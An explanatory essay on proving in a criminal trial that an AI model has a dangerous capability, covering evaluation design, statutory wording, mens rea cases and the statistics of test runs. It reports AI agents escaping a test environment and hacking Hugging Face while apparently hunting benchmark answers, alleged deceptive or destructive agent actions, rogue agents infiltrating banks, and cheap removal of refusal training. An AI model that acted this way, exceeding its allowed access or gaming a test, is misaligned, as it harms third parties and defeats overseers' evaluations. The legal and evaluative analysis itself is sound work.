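# Proving in a criminal trial that an AI model has a dangerous capability

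## What a capability test is and what a criminal trial demands

AI developers and governments test new models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. These tests, called capability evaluations, usually consist of a set of tasks that testers run many times and score. Until now the results have mostly informed decisions about whether and how to release a model. Lawmakers have begun to write offences that depend on what an AI system can do. To prove such an offence, a prosecutor would have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the system has the capability, and the obvious evidence would be the results of these evaluations.

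In a hypothetical case, federal prosecutors charge a company with releasing a model able to attack a computer network on its own. Nobody has caught the model attacking anyone, and the main evidence is forty test runs. In each run, testers put the model on one machine in a simulated office network and told it to reach the server holding the payroll files. It succeeded in twelve runs. The prosecution's expert tells the jury that the model can therefore carry out a network attack. The company's lawyer answers that the network was a mock-up with security holes the testers had put there, and that the version on sale refuses such requests. The jurors must decide whether the model had the ability described in the charge.

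### From a threat to a score

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual process for testing a model's capabilities in four steps. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that estimate its ability to do so, try to get it to do those tasks, and, if it succeeds, trigger some action such as holding back its release.

What counts as success depends on the threat being tested. "A network attack" could mean guessing one password or moving undetected through a bank's systems for weeks. The testers in the invented case chose an intruder who already controls an ordinary employee's computer and wants to get into the payroll server. A defence lawyer will notice that this leaves out how the intruder got in.

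Testers can't attack a real company to see whether a model would succeed, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe or simplified stand-ins for the dangerous ones. For a network attack, they can build a fairly close replica from virtual machines running ordinary software with some known weaknesses. They put a secret string of characters on the target machine, which the model can report only if it got in. For biological weapons, the stand-in is further from the real thing. It may be a set of questions about laboratory procedure or an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model.

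Testers run a capability test on a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) together with its settings. Companies often update a product without changing its name, so a result for one snapshot applies to the product only by inference. A language model alone only produces text, so testers wrap it in a harness, software that passes the model's text to a command line, returns the output, keeps notes as the record grows, and stops the run when the budget is used up. The same snapshot can fail with a poor harness and succeed with a good one. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance, and it can include rewording the prompts, adding tools or training the model further.

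Testers repeat the runs because a model may respond differently to the same input. An article on criminal liability for generative AI, published by Mondaq, treats this variability as one of the technology's main legal difficulties. Scoring the payroll task is simple because the model either reported the secret string or didn't. Testers may also give partial credit for getting halfway, and they should read the logs, because a model sometimes reaches the answer through a flaw in the test environment that no real network would have.

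Twelve successes in forty runs is a success rate of 30 per cent. How dangerous that is depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance, an attacker who can try ten times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If the defenders shut everything down after the first failed attempt, the probability of success is 30 per cent.

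Finally, the evaluators compare the score with a threshold, ideally one they set beforehand. The threshold might be a success rate, the performance of a human expert, or a level of danger described in the developer's safety policy.

Developers run many of these tests themselves and publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany a model. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all report evaluating some dangerous capabilities. Government institutes, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and a few nonprofit groups also test models. In a prosecution, the defendant may therefore be one of the main producers of the evidence.

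### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The forty runs measured capability, which is what the model can do when testers ask it to and push it to succeed. Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted. A model might be able to take over the payroll server but never try unless somebody tells it to. To look for propensity, testers give the model an unrelated job and watch whether it breaks into systems along the way.

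Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account controls that stop users from accessing a capability. Testers measuring the full extent of a capability have good reason to remove these safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators may need models without safety training, and the freedom to train them further, even when the public has only monitored access. The jury in the invented case might therefore hear about a version of the model that no customer ever used.

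A single paragraph of a civil complaint makes allegations about capability, propensity and safeguards. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the models can find new vulnerabilities and carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which is a claim about capability. It also alleges that they behave unpredictably and can often take destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task, which is closer to propensity, and that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it experiments. No court has tested these allegations, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*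 points out. OpenAI replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

The episode also shows how hard the three are to separate outside a laboratory. The break-in happened while OpenAI was running a benchmark of the ability to find and exploit software flaws. IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face's investigators believe the agent went looking for the benchmark's solutions instead of solving the challenge. Nobody had given it Hugging Face as a target, so the break-in is evidence of propensity. It is also very good evidence of capability, better than any simulation in that the systems were real. But OpenAI says the main model involved had reduced safeguards, so the break-in doesn't establish what a released version would have done.

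Evidence on one of these questions can be worthless on another. Forty runs in which testers ordered an attack are almost no evidence of what the model does unasked. Strong filters are a poor answer to a charge about what the underlying model can do, but possibly a complete answer to a charge about what the company released to the public. Which charge the company faces depends on how the legislature worded the offence.

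### Elements, burden and standard of proof

To convict a defendant, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence. The Mondaq article explains that these elements are generally of two kinds, a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a culpable mental state (*mens rea*). For most ordinary crimes the mental state is knowledge, meaning that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, whether or not they knew it was against the law.

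Suppose the offence in the invented case requires proof that the company released the model, that the model was able to attack a network, and that the company knew it could. The forty runs bear directly on the second element. They help prove the third only if the company had seen them, or something like them, before the release.

Juries take the mental element seriously even when the danger is obvious. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto car killed three people. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and consciously disregarded it to save money. The jury acquitted, and the Mondaq article cites the acquittal as a sign of how high the bar for conviction is.

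The prosecution bears the burden of proof throughout the trial, so a defendant doesn't have to prove that its model is harmless or call any witnesses. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact necessary to constitute the crime. The Court reversed a New York judge's finding that a twelve-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's purse. State law let the judge decide on the civil standard, and he had acknowledged that the proof might not meet the criminal one.

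In a civil suit, a fact is proved if it is more likely true than not. The criminal standard is much higher, though courts have generally declined to express it as a percentage, and English judges tell juries that they must be sure. A juror who thinks it 70 per cent likely that the model could attack a real network should find that fact proved in a civil suit but acquit in a criminal trial.

That 70 per cent is a juror's confidence in a fact, and it is unrelated to the model's 30 per cent success rate, which is how often the model reached the server. A model that succeeds in three runs out of ten may leave a juror with no doubt that it can do the task. If the task was too easy, though, even a perfect score may leave plenty of doubt about whether the model has the dangerous capability.

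The judge decides admissibility, which is whether the jurors may hear the evidence at all. For expert testimony in federal court, the judge applies Rule 702 of the rules of evidence, and the prosecution need only show that the rule's conditions are more likely than not met. The jury then decides weight, which is how far to believe the evidence and what it proves. Jurors may accept everything the expert says about the forty runs and still doubt that a mock-up resembles a working office. A federal jury must be unanimous to convict. The judge can acquit when no reasonable jury could convict on the evidence, but can't order a jury to convict.

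A ruling that lets the test results in means only that the judge found it more likely than not that the expert's method is reliable enough to admit. The prosecution must still prove its case to the jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Tests that grew up around caution

Evaluators developed these tests to help people decide whether to go ahead with a model. A laboratory that mistakes a harmless model for a dangerous one loses some time and money, but the opposite mistake may contribute to a disaster, so it makes sense to act on a fairly weak warning. The priority is reversed in criminal law. Justice Harlan wrote in his *Winship* concurrence that society regards convicting an innocent person as far worse than letting a guilty one go free.

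Barnett and Thiergart explain that a proxy task supports a claim of safety only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task, so that a model that fails the proxy can't do the dangerous task either. A prosecutor needs the converse, that a model that passes the proxy *can* do the dangerous task, and the design of the proxy doesn't guarantee this. For example, lawyers need to be able to read, but that isn't enough to practise law.

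Scholefield and colleagues report the same worry in the context of policy, citing the researcher Luca Righetti. He argues that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test probably doesn't pose that risk, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers questions about biology may not help a non-expert build a weapon. Righetti suggests starting with a test that would persuade anyone, such as a randomised controlled trial of whether non-experts could create bioweapons, and working backwards to look for a practical version. His advice was for policymakers, but a prosecutor could reasonably follow it too.

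People who write about AI policy also disagree about who should carry the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti, who assumes that governments will have to show danger, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to produce affirmative evidence of safety. A regulator could adopt either rule, but a criminal court cannot make the accused company prove its model safe.

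Test results can still help a prosecutor. AISI's caution that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe concerns the difficulty of proving that an ability is absent. It is easier to prove that a model has an ability. A model that reached the payroll server twelve times has shown that it can do so in the test, and if the testers elicited its abilities badly, its score probably understates them. The prosecution's case is weakest where it infers from success in the mock-up that the model could do the same in the real world.

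### Whether such a trial has happened

No criminal trial appears to have tested a capability finding, the conclusion that a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Six news searches on 4 December 2026 found no such trial and no charge that would lead to one. The searches covered mostly American news since mid-October and no case-law databases, so an obscure or foreign case could exist. The only scheduled criminal trial they found with a connection to an AI laboratory is that of a man accused of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room, which a judge has set for 20 January (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

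Some prosecutors are investigating AI companies, though. NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* reports that Arizona has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other companies over what its attorney general calls the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue agents. It adds that an investigation need not lead to charges. Florida is pursuing both a civil suit and a criminal investigation against OpenAI. FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* reports that investigators there are asking what executives knew about the behaviour of the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, in conversations that allegedly contributed to crimes.

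On 5 November the US Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving "super intelligence". MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* explains that this is the Trump administration's term for AI. On 3 December the department announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI (US Department of Justice, 2026, *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance*).

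The existing federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits the July break-in poorly. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no person at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not look to a charge under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, partly disagreed, arguing that after several such incidents a company can hardly claim not to know what its models can do. On his argument, a model's capability is evidence of what the company knew, although the statute does not require prosecutors to prove that capability.

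## What the wording of the offence makes the prosecution prove

Under the existing hacking statute, a model's capability is at most evidence of what the company knew. Two American bills and one British law make what a system can do, or what somebody built it to do, part of the offence. The evidence a prosecutor needs then depends on a few words in the definition.

American machine-gun law has had this problem for decades. The National Firearms Act, which requires owners to register certain weapons, defines a machine gun as one that "shoots, is designed to shoot, or can be readily restored to shoot" automatically, meaning more than one shot for each pull of the trigger. A prosecutor can prove that a rifle shoots automatically by having someone fire it. Drawings and parts can show that the maker designed it to do so, even if the gun doesn't work. For "readily restored", a firearms expert has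 to tell the jury how much work it would take to make the rifle fire automatically. The AI laws and bills use similar phrases.

### Exhibiting an ability and being capable of something

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a ban on artificial superintelligence on 3 September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they issued that day, defines the term as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" humanity's disempowerment, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

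The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September and published the full text. Stan (2026) summarises it in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The bill had no number that day, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and is still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

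By the time they introduced the bill, the sponsors had changed their description of what they wanted to ban. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a version that covers an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", so matching people is no longer enough. This version also drops "undermining" the government and keeps only overthrowing it. Neither it nor Stan's summary mentions easy modification. The bill's definitions may still include that phrase, since a short description can leave out words that a bill keeps, and a later drafter worried about removable safeguards might well use it.

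"Exhibits" is the easiest of these words to prove. In the invented case of the payroll server, the testers have logs of the model exhibiting an ability twelve times, so their expert mostly has to describe what happened. The defence will reply that the ability appeared only in a version stripped of its safeguards, inside the testers' own harness, and that the version on sale refuses. That reply would be much weaker if the statute said "is capable of", because a thing can be capable of what its maker prevents it from doing. The choice of verb may therefore decide whether safeguards matter to the jury at all. A separate question is how hard testers may push a system before its behaviour stops counting as its own. Gun owners have faced a similar question, in *Olofson*.

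"Sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" is a form of "is capable of", and it has the opposite difficulty because a court will never have a usable log of a system disempowering humanity. The expert would have to rely on things the model did in tests, such as breaking into networks or persuading people to act, and argue that together they amount to the ability in the statute. Although each test result might be reliable, that conclusion is a forecast about an event with no precedent, and a careful expert asked on cross-examination whether she was sure of it would probably say no.

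The comparison with human performance needs a different kind of expert evidence. An expert has to specify which humans the model is compared with, since it may beat the average adult at contract law but lose to a good solicitor. An expert also has to decide how to count domains. Suppose the prosecution's expert divides cognitive work into twenty domains and the model beats people in eleven, which is a majority. Six of those eleven are kinds of programming. The defence expert treats programming as one domain, so the model beats people in only six of fifteen. The experts would then disagree about whether the company committed a crime, even though they agree on every test score. Unless the bill or a regulator supplies a list of domains, the jury would have to choose between the two ways of counting them.

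Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems showing "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to uplift the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Testers already try to measure some of these. They can run an uplift study for weapons design, though the bill would need to specify how much help is too much. Current chatbots can usually write a convincing lie when asked. If that counts as a capacity to deceive, prosecutors could easily prove this element, and the judge would have to decide whether Congress can have meant something so broad.

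Sanders and Casar have also included an offence that needs no capability evidence. Their bill would pause work on advanced AI systems. Stan reports that the section-by-section summary defines these as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. A prosecutor can prove the number of operations from purchase records and training logs. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach the threshold in about 29 days. The expert witness would mostly analyse records rather than test the model, and the jury wouldn't have to imagine an attack. Because the sponsors' penalties apply to breaches of the pause as well as the ban, a prosecutor with a choice would probably charge the breach of the pause.

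The penalties also extend to anyone who "attempts to violate" the prohibitions. Under federal law, an attempt generally requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, but not success. A company that set out to build a superintelligence, and said so in its business plan, might be guilty even if the result fell short of that, and the main evidence would be its emails and budgets.

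### How easy "easily" has to be

The words "can easily be modified to exhibit" refer to a system that doesn't yet exist. The closest case is *United States v. One TRW, Model M14*, which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided in 2006. The rifle is the named defendant because the case was a civil forfeiture, a suit in which the government claims a piece of property. The M14 was an army rifle capable of automatic fire. This one didn't fire automatically as it stood, and the owner and the government disagreed about whether it could readily be restored to do so.

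The court drew a list of considerations from earlier decisions: the time the work would take, how easy it was, the expertise and equipment it needed, whether parts were available, the expense, how much of the weapon would have to change, and whether the work would damage it. The court ruled for the government. In one of the earlier decisions, from 1973, the Eighth Circuit accepted as readily restorable a gun that needed about eight hours of work in a properly equipped machine shop. In another, from 1980, a trial court in Washington found that weapons were not readily restorable when the work needed a master gunsmith and some $65,000 worth of equipment.

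These factors also apply well to AI models. Consider two hypothetical models, neither of which will attack a network in the form its developer released. Model A has the necessary skills but refuses, and anyone can download its weights. Model B is a good programmer but loses track after the first few steps of an attack, and it would need further training to learn the rest.

| M14 factor | Model A: remove the refusals | Model B: teach the missing skill |
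|---|---|---|
| Time | An afternoon | Ten weeks |
| Ease | Run a published script | Several failed attempts first |
| Expertise | A competent programmer | Specialists in model training and network security |
| Equipment | One rented server | Several hundred chips |
| Parts | Example prompts found online | Practice networks that nobody sells |
| Expense | $300 | $3 million |
| Extent of change | Same skills, different manners | A skill it never had |
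| Damage | Little | Perhaps some loss of other skills |

Model A resembles the gun that took eight hours in the machine shop, and its numbers are plausible. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported undoing the refusal training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. Model B is more like the guns that needed a master gunsmith, so a prosecution of its developer that relied on the word "easily" should fail.

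Cases in between are harder. Suppose a team of four testers spent two weeks and $40,000 training a model until it could reach the payroll server. The best expert witness is whoever did the work, because she can tell the jury how long it took, how much it cost and how many things went wrong. Her skill then becomes an issue in the trial, since most people might never have managed what her team did in two weeks. The defence will also say that she made the dangerous model herself. That objection would be strong if the statute said only "exhibits", but it is weak if the statute says "can easily be modified", because the statute then covers what the model can do after modification, and the two sides can argue only about how much effort the modification took.

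The factors don't settle whose effort counts. Spending three million dollars and ten weeks would be a serious obstacle for a criminal gang but routine for the laboratory that trained the model. If the offence is developing the system, a prosecutor could argue that "easily" means easily for the defendant, and on that reading Model B's developer could be convicted. The gun cases suggest otherwise, because the courts considered the tools, parts and skills needed in general. The owner in the 1980 case would probably not have lost his guns just because he was a master gunsmith. A legislature could settle the question by adding a phrase such as "by a person with ordinary technical skill".

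Restoring also differs from modifying. To restore a gun is to return it to a condition it once had. Removing Model A's refusals fits that fairly well, because most developers train a model's abilities first and its refusals afterwards, so the removal returns it to an earlier state. Model B never had the skill, so giving it the skill would not be restoring it. Sanders and Casar's summary uses "modified", which covers both cases, so only "easily" keeps ordinary models out of the definition. "Modified" may also cover changes that leave the weights alone. Their definition is of an AI *system*, and a better harness is arguably a modification to the system, so a few days spent writing software around the model could count.

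The M14 decision is a limited guide to a criminal trial because it was a civil case, with a lower standard of proof, and because a list of eight unweighted considerations works better for a judge than for twelve jurors who must all be sure. A model's assessment against that list can also change over time. As training methods get cheaper and people publish better scripts, a model that was hard to modify on release day may be easy to modify a year later, so the prosecution has to tie its evidence to the date in the charge.

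### What the maker built it for

The British wording depends much less on measuring a model's ability. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 of making or adapting a thing "for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence, and the maximum sentence is five years. "Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. That would cover a model's weights, a website, or a small add-on file trained to steer an ordinary image generator towards a particular kind of picture. The section was not in force at the end of July 2026, when the government's legislation site still marked it as prospective.

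"Made or adapted for" refers to purpose. English law has used the phrase since 1953 for offensive weapons, which include any article "made or adapted for use for causing injury". The Court of Appeal held in *R v Simpson* (1983) that a flick knife is by its nature made for that, whereas a kitchen knife is not, however well it cuts. Similarly, an ordinary image model that users can trick into producing abuse images is not made or adapted for producing them, even if it gets perfect scores on a capability test, but an add-on file trained on hundreds of abuse images is.

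A forensic examiner would therefore want the training images, the captions, the file names, the record of when the defendant ran the training, and whatever he told his customers. Running the model helps to show what it is for, but a generator made for the prohibited purpose still seems to fall within the wording of the offence even if it works badly. Likewise, for the payroll model, if the offence were releasing a system "made for" attacking networks, the forty runs would prove very little, and the prosecutor would do better to ask why the company had trained the model on stolen passwords, if it had.

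A person charged with possessing, supplying or offering a generator has a defence if he proves that he did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. The prosecution usually carries the burden of proof, but here it falls on the defendant. This defence is not open to someone charged with making or adapting a generator, presumably because a person who makes a thing for a purpose knows that purpose. Someone who was sent a generator unasked has a defence to possessing it if he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Where a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to it or connived at it is also guilty.

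Section 72 contains no defence for developers who want to test their models. In November 2025 the government announced a plan to let authorised developers and child-protection bodies test AI models for this ability, but permission for that testing would have to come from another provision. Section 72 protects acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime or for the purposes of criminal proceedings, as well as the work of the security services and of Ofcom, the communications regulator. Expert witnesses for either side should be able to rely on the protection for criminal proceedings. The developer of a general-purpose model hardly needs a defence under this section, because it hasn't made a generator in the statutory sense. Its main legal risk is the older offence of making indecent images, which its testers might commit if the model produced one during a test.

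### Knowledge of what the thing can do

The Supreme Court decided in *Staples v. United States* (1994) that prosecutors in a machine-gun case must prove the defendant knew the gun could fire automatically, as well as proving that it could. Federal agents found a rifle in Harold Staples's home. It was an AR-15, the civilian version of the army's M-16, but someone had filed away a metal stop that keeps M-16 parts out and had fitted several of those parts. When agents tested the rifle, it fired more than one shot for a single pull of the trigger. Staples testified that it had never done so for him and that it barely worked as an ordinary rifle. The trial judge refused to tell the jury that the government had to prove he knew it would fire automatically, and the jury convicted him.

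The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the government had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Staples knew of the features that made his rifle a machine gun, although the statute does not mention knowledge. The Court relied on the long history of lawful gun ownership in America and on the possible ten-year sentence, which seemed too severe for an innocent mistake. It added that a prosecutor can prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence, and that anyone who has fired an automatic weapon will have noticed that it is automatic.

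If Congress passed an AI capability offence that didn't mention knowledge, a defendant would cite *Staples*. Prosecutors would answer with *United States v. Freed* (1971), where the Court upheld charges over unregistered hand grenades without proof that the defendants knew the grenades were unregistered, because nobody would be surprised that the law regulates grenades. They would argue that training a frontier model is more like owning grenades than owning a rifle. Even if it is, the comparison wouldn't help them much, because the men in *Freed* knew they had grenades. A developer who honestly believed its model couldn't attack a network would be in Staples's position. If the offence also covered models that could easily be modified to gain the capability, the same reasoning would require proof that the developer knew how little work the modification needed.

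The Sanders–Casar bill apparently contains a mental element. Tom's Guide reports that company decision-makers, and individuals outside any company, face prison if they violate the law "recklessly". In criminal law that usually means being aware of a serious risk and taking it anyway. A prosecutor would need to show that a particular executive had been told, or had worked out, that the system might meet the definition. A test result in an engineer's files would not prove this unless the prosecutor also showed that it had reached the executive.

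Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy chose a lower standard in their AI Agent Accountability Act, which Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October. As MeriTalk describes it, the Act would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they fail to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when they "knew, or had reason to know", of an agent's hacking capabilities. Hawley's outline, reported the day before in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, covered only companies that *know* their agents are capable of criminal conduct. The added words would matter if, for example, a company never ran the forty tests but had seen the previous version of its model succeed in ten runs out of forty. It could deny knowing what the new version could do, but would have a hard time denying that it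 had reason to know.

The required mental state also affects whether a company benefits from not testing. If only actual knowledge counts, a laboratory that tests carefully creates evidence that could be used against it, while one that doesn't test can say, as Staples did, that it didn't know. Federal courts already limit this by treating someone who deliberately avoids confirming a fact he believes highly probable as if he knew it. "Reason to know" goes much further, because it also covers developers who were merely careless. Congress can make carelessness a ground for prison if it says so clearly, as it would with this wording, though some will object that it is a poor ground.

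Under this bill, capability might be the least contested part of the case. Its sponsors have hacking incidents in mind, and if an agent has broken into a hospital's computers, the prosecutor doesn't need forty runs in a mock-up to show that it could. The experts would argue about what the company had seen beforehand and whether its safeguards were reasonable. The dispute over safeguards would resemble a product-liability suit, with evidence about what other laboratories do, what the missing filter would have cost, and whether it would have stopped the attack. If the final text allowed a prosecution without an incident, the prosecutor would again need test results. She would also need to know how much ability counts as "hacking capabilities", since nearly every coding agent can run a password-guessing program.

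MeriTalk reports that a separate rule would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss through hacking. Read literally, this wording requires the agent itself to be reckless, and the law provides no way to prove a program's state of mind. The phrase probably comes from the existing hacking statute, which punishes people who intentionally break into a computer and recklessly cause damage. If the drafters meant the operator's recklessness, the prosecution would have to show that the operator was aware the agent might do harm, and evidence of the agent's capabilities would matter only to the extent that the operator had seen it.

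## From a test score to a finding that the model is dangerous

When an offence does depend on what the model can do, the prosecution's expert has to get from a set of test runs to a statement about the world. In the payroll case, her reasoning written out step by step is:

1. In 12 of the 40 runs, the scoring program recorded that the model had reported the secret string.
2. So the model broke into the payroll server in 12 runs.
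3. So it can break into the testers' mock-up about three times in ten.
4. So it can break into the network of a working office.
5. So somebody could use it to do the harm the legislature had in mind.

Each step requires assumptions. To count the recorded passes as real break-ins, she assumes the scoring is right and the model didn't find a shortcut. To infer a general rate from twelve successes in forty runs, she assumes those runs are a fair sample of what this snapshot does in this set-up. To extend the result to an office, she assumes the mock-up contains whatever makes a real network hard to attack. To get from there to harm, she assumes somebody would have the access, the motive and any skills the model lacks.

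Doubts about each inference add up. A juror who is 95 per cent sure of each of the four inferences, given the ones before it, should be only about 81 per cent sure of the conclusion (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

How far down the list the prosecution has to go depends on the statute. If the statute uses the word "exhibits", the prosecution might be able to stop at the mock-up. Hawley and Murphy's "hacking capabilities" probably requires proof about real networks, and the disempowerment clause in Sanders and Casar's summary requires proof all the way to the harm.

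### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026 AISI, the British government institute, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, this was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

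Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. The usual method for small samples, the exact or Clopper–Pearson interval, finds the lowest and highest rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, the 95 per cent interval extends from 6.7 per cent, or about one in fifteen, to 65.2 per cent, or nearly two in three. At the lower rate, ten runs would produce three or more successes only 2.5 per cent of the time. At the higher rate, they would produce three or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time.

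If the statute uses the word "can", the width of that interval hardly matters, because one genuine success is enough and AISI recorded three. "Reliably can" is harder to prove. Suppose a judge told the jury that "reliably" means more often than not. A model with a true success rate of exactly one half would still have three or fewer successes in ten tries about 17 per cent of the time, so AISI's result doesn't rule out a rate that high, but comes nowhere near proving it. A prosecutor would answer that attackers can try again, and that even at the bottom of the interval, ten independent tries would produce at least one success about half the time.

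Some published scores count the tasks a model completed at least once, not how often it succeeded. Irregular, a security company, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ten long attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an average success rate of 59 per cent, and also reports that the model succeeded at least once on nine of the ten. A juror who hears "nine out of ten" will probably take it for a success rate. An "at least once" score also tends to rise with the number of attempts, so the expert should tell the jury how many there were.

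More runs narrow the interval, but slowly. The invented result of twelve successes in forty runs has the same 30 per cent success rate as AISI's three in ten. Its interval is about 17 to 47 per cent, roughly half as wide for four times as many runs. Testers may not be able to afford many more runs, since AISI allowed each one on the simulated network up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

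The interval also applies only to the version that the testers ran. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved later in its development, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. On those counts alone, the improvement could be luck, because two identical models would differ by that much about 37 per cent of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier one had never finished. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that people who disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had partly been talking about different versions, and two expert witnesses could easily do the same.

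### Failures and what they prove

The defence may run tests too. Suppose its expert tries the payroll attack ten times and the model fails every time. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is then about 26 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. To bring the bound below 5 per cent, she would need 59 failures in 59 attempts.

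Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, set this up as a formal test of whether a model's success rate is below a chosen safety threshold. They applied it to published evaluations and found that several well-known reports of a missing capability were based on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them. They also describe a procedure that checks results as they come in and can stop early. When the capability is absent, this procedure needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average.

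If the model's true success rate were 30 per cent, as the prosecution's forty runs suggest, it would fail ten times in a row less than 3 per cent of the time. The experts more likely tested different things, perhaps because one of them gave the model a better harness or a larger token budget. The defence's ten failures might still be enough to make a juror hesitate.

A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Cooling Tower tests a model's ability to attack industrial control systems, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. AISI therefore warned that the failure didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

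All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, meaning no run affects another, and that each run has the same chance of success. Testers can break these assumptions by accident. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI model attacking a practice target took advantage of progress a different model had already made on it. If the payroll testers didn't restore the network between runs, earlier successes may have made later ones easier, and the twelve would be weaker evidence than twelve independent successes.

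### When a recorded pass isn't a real one

Scoring can also go wrong. Suppose the model can't do the task and the grader wrongly passes 5 per cent of failed runs. The chance of at least one recorded success in ten runs is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and the chance of three or more is about 1 per cent. One pass in ten would therefore be very weak evidence, but three would be hard to explain as random grading errors. In the payroll case, the same grader would credit an incapable model with twelve successes in forty runs less than once in a million times.

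That 1 per cent is the chance of seeing three or more passes if the model is incapable. A prosecutor who presents it as the chance that the model is incapable commits the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose testers examine a hundred incapable models and one capable model that always passes. About one of the hundred will get three or more false passes, so about two models will look capable, and one of them won't be. A similar problem arises when testers try a single model on many tasks. Over twenty separate tests of ten runs each, an incapable model has about a 21 per cent chance of three or more false passes on at least one test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give corrections for testing several capabilities at once. A defence lawyer should ask how many tests the prosecution's expert ran before getting the result used in the charge.

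The 1 per cent figure also holds only if grading errors are random, and many aren't. If the testers left the secret string in a file that the model could read from its first machine, an incapable model might pass ten times out of ten, and running the test another hundred times would only repeat the mistake. An expert who has read the logs can address grading errors better than any statistic can, by taking the jury through the commands the model typed, from the employee's computer to the payroll server.

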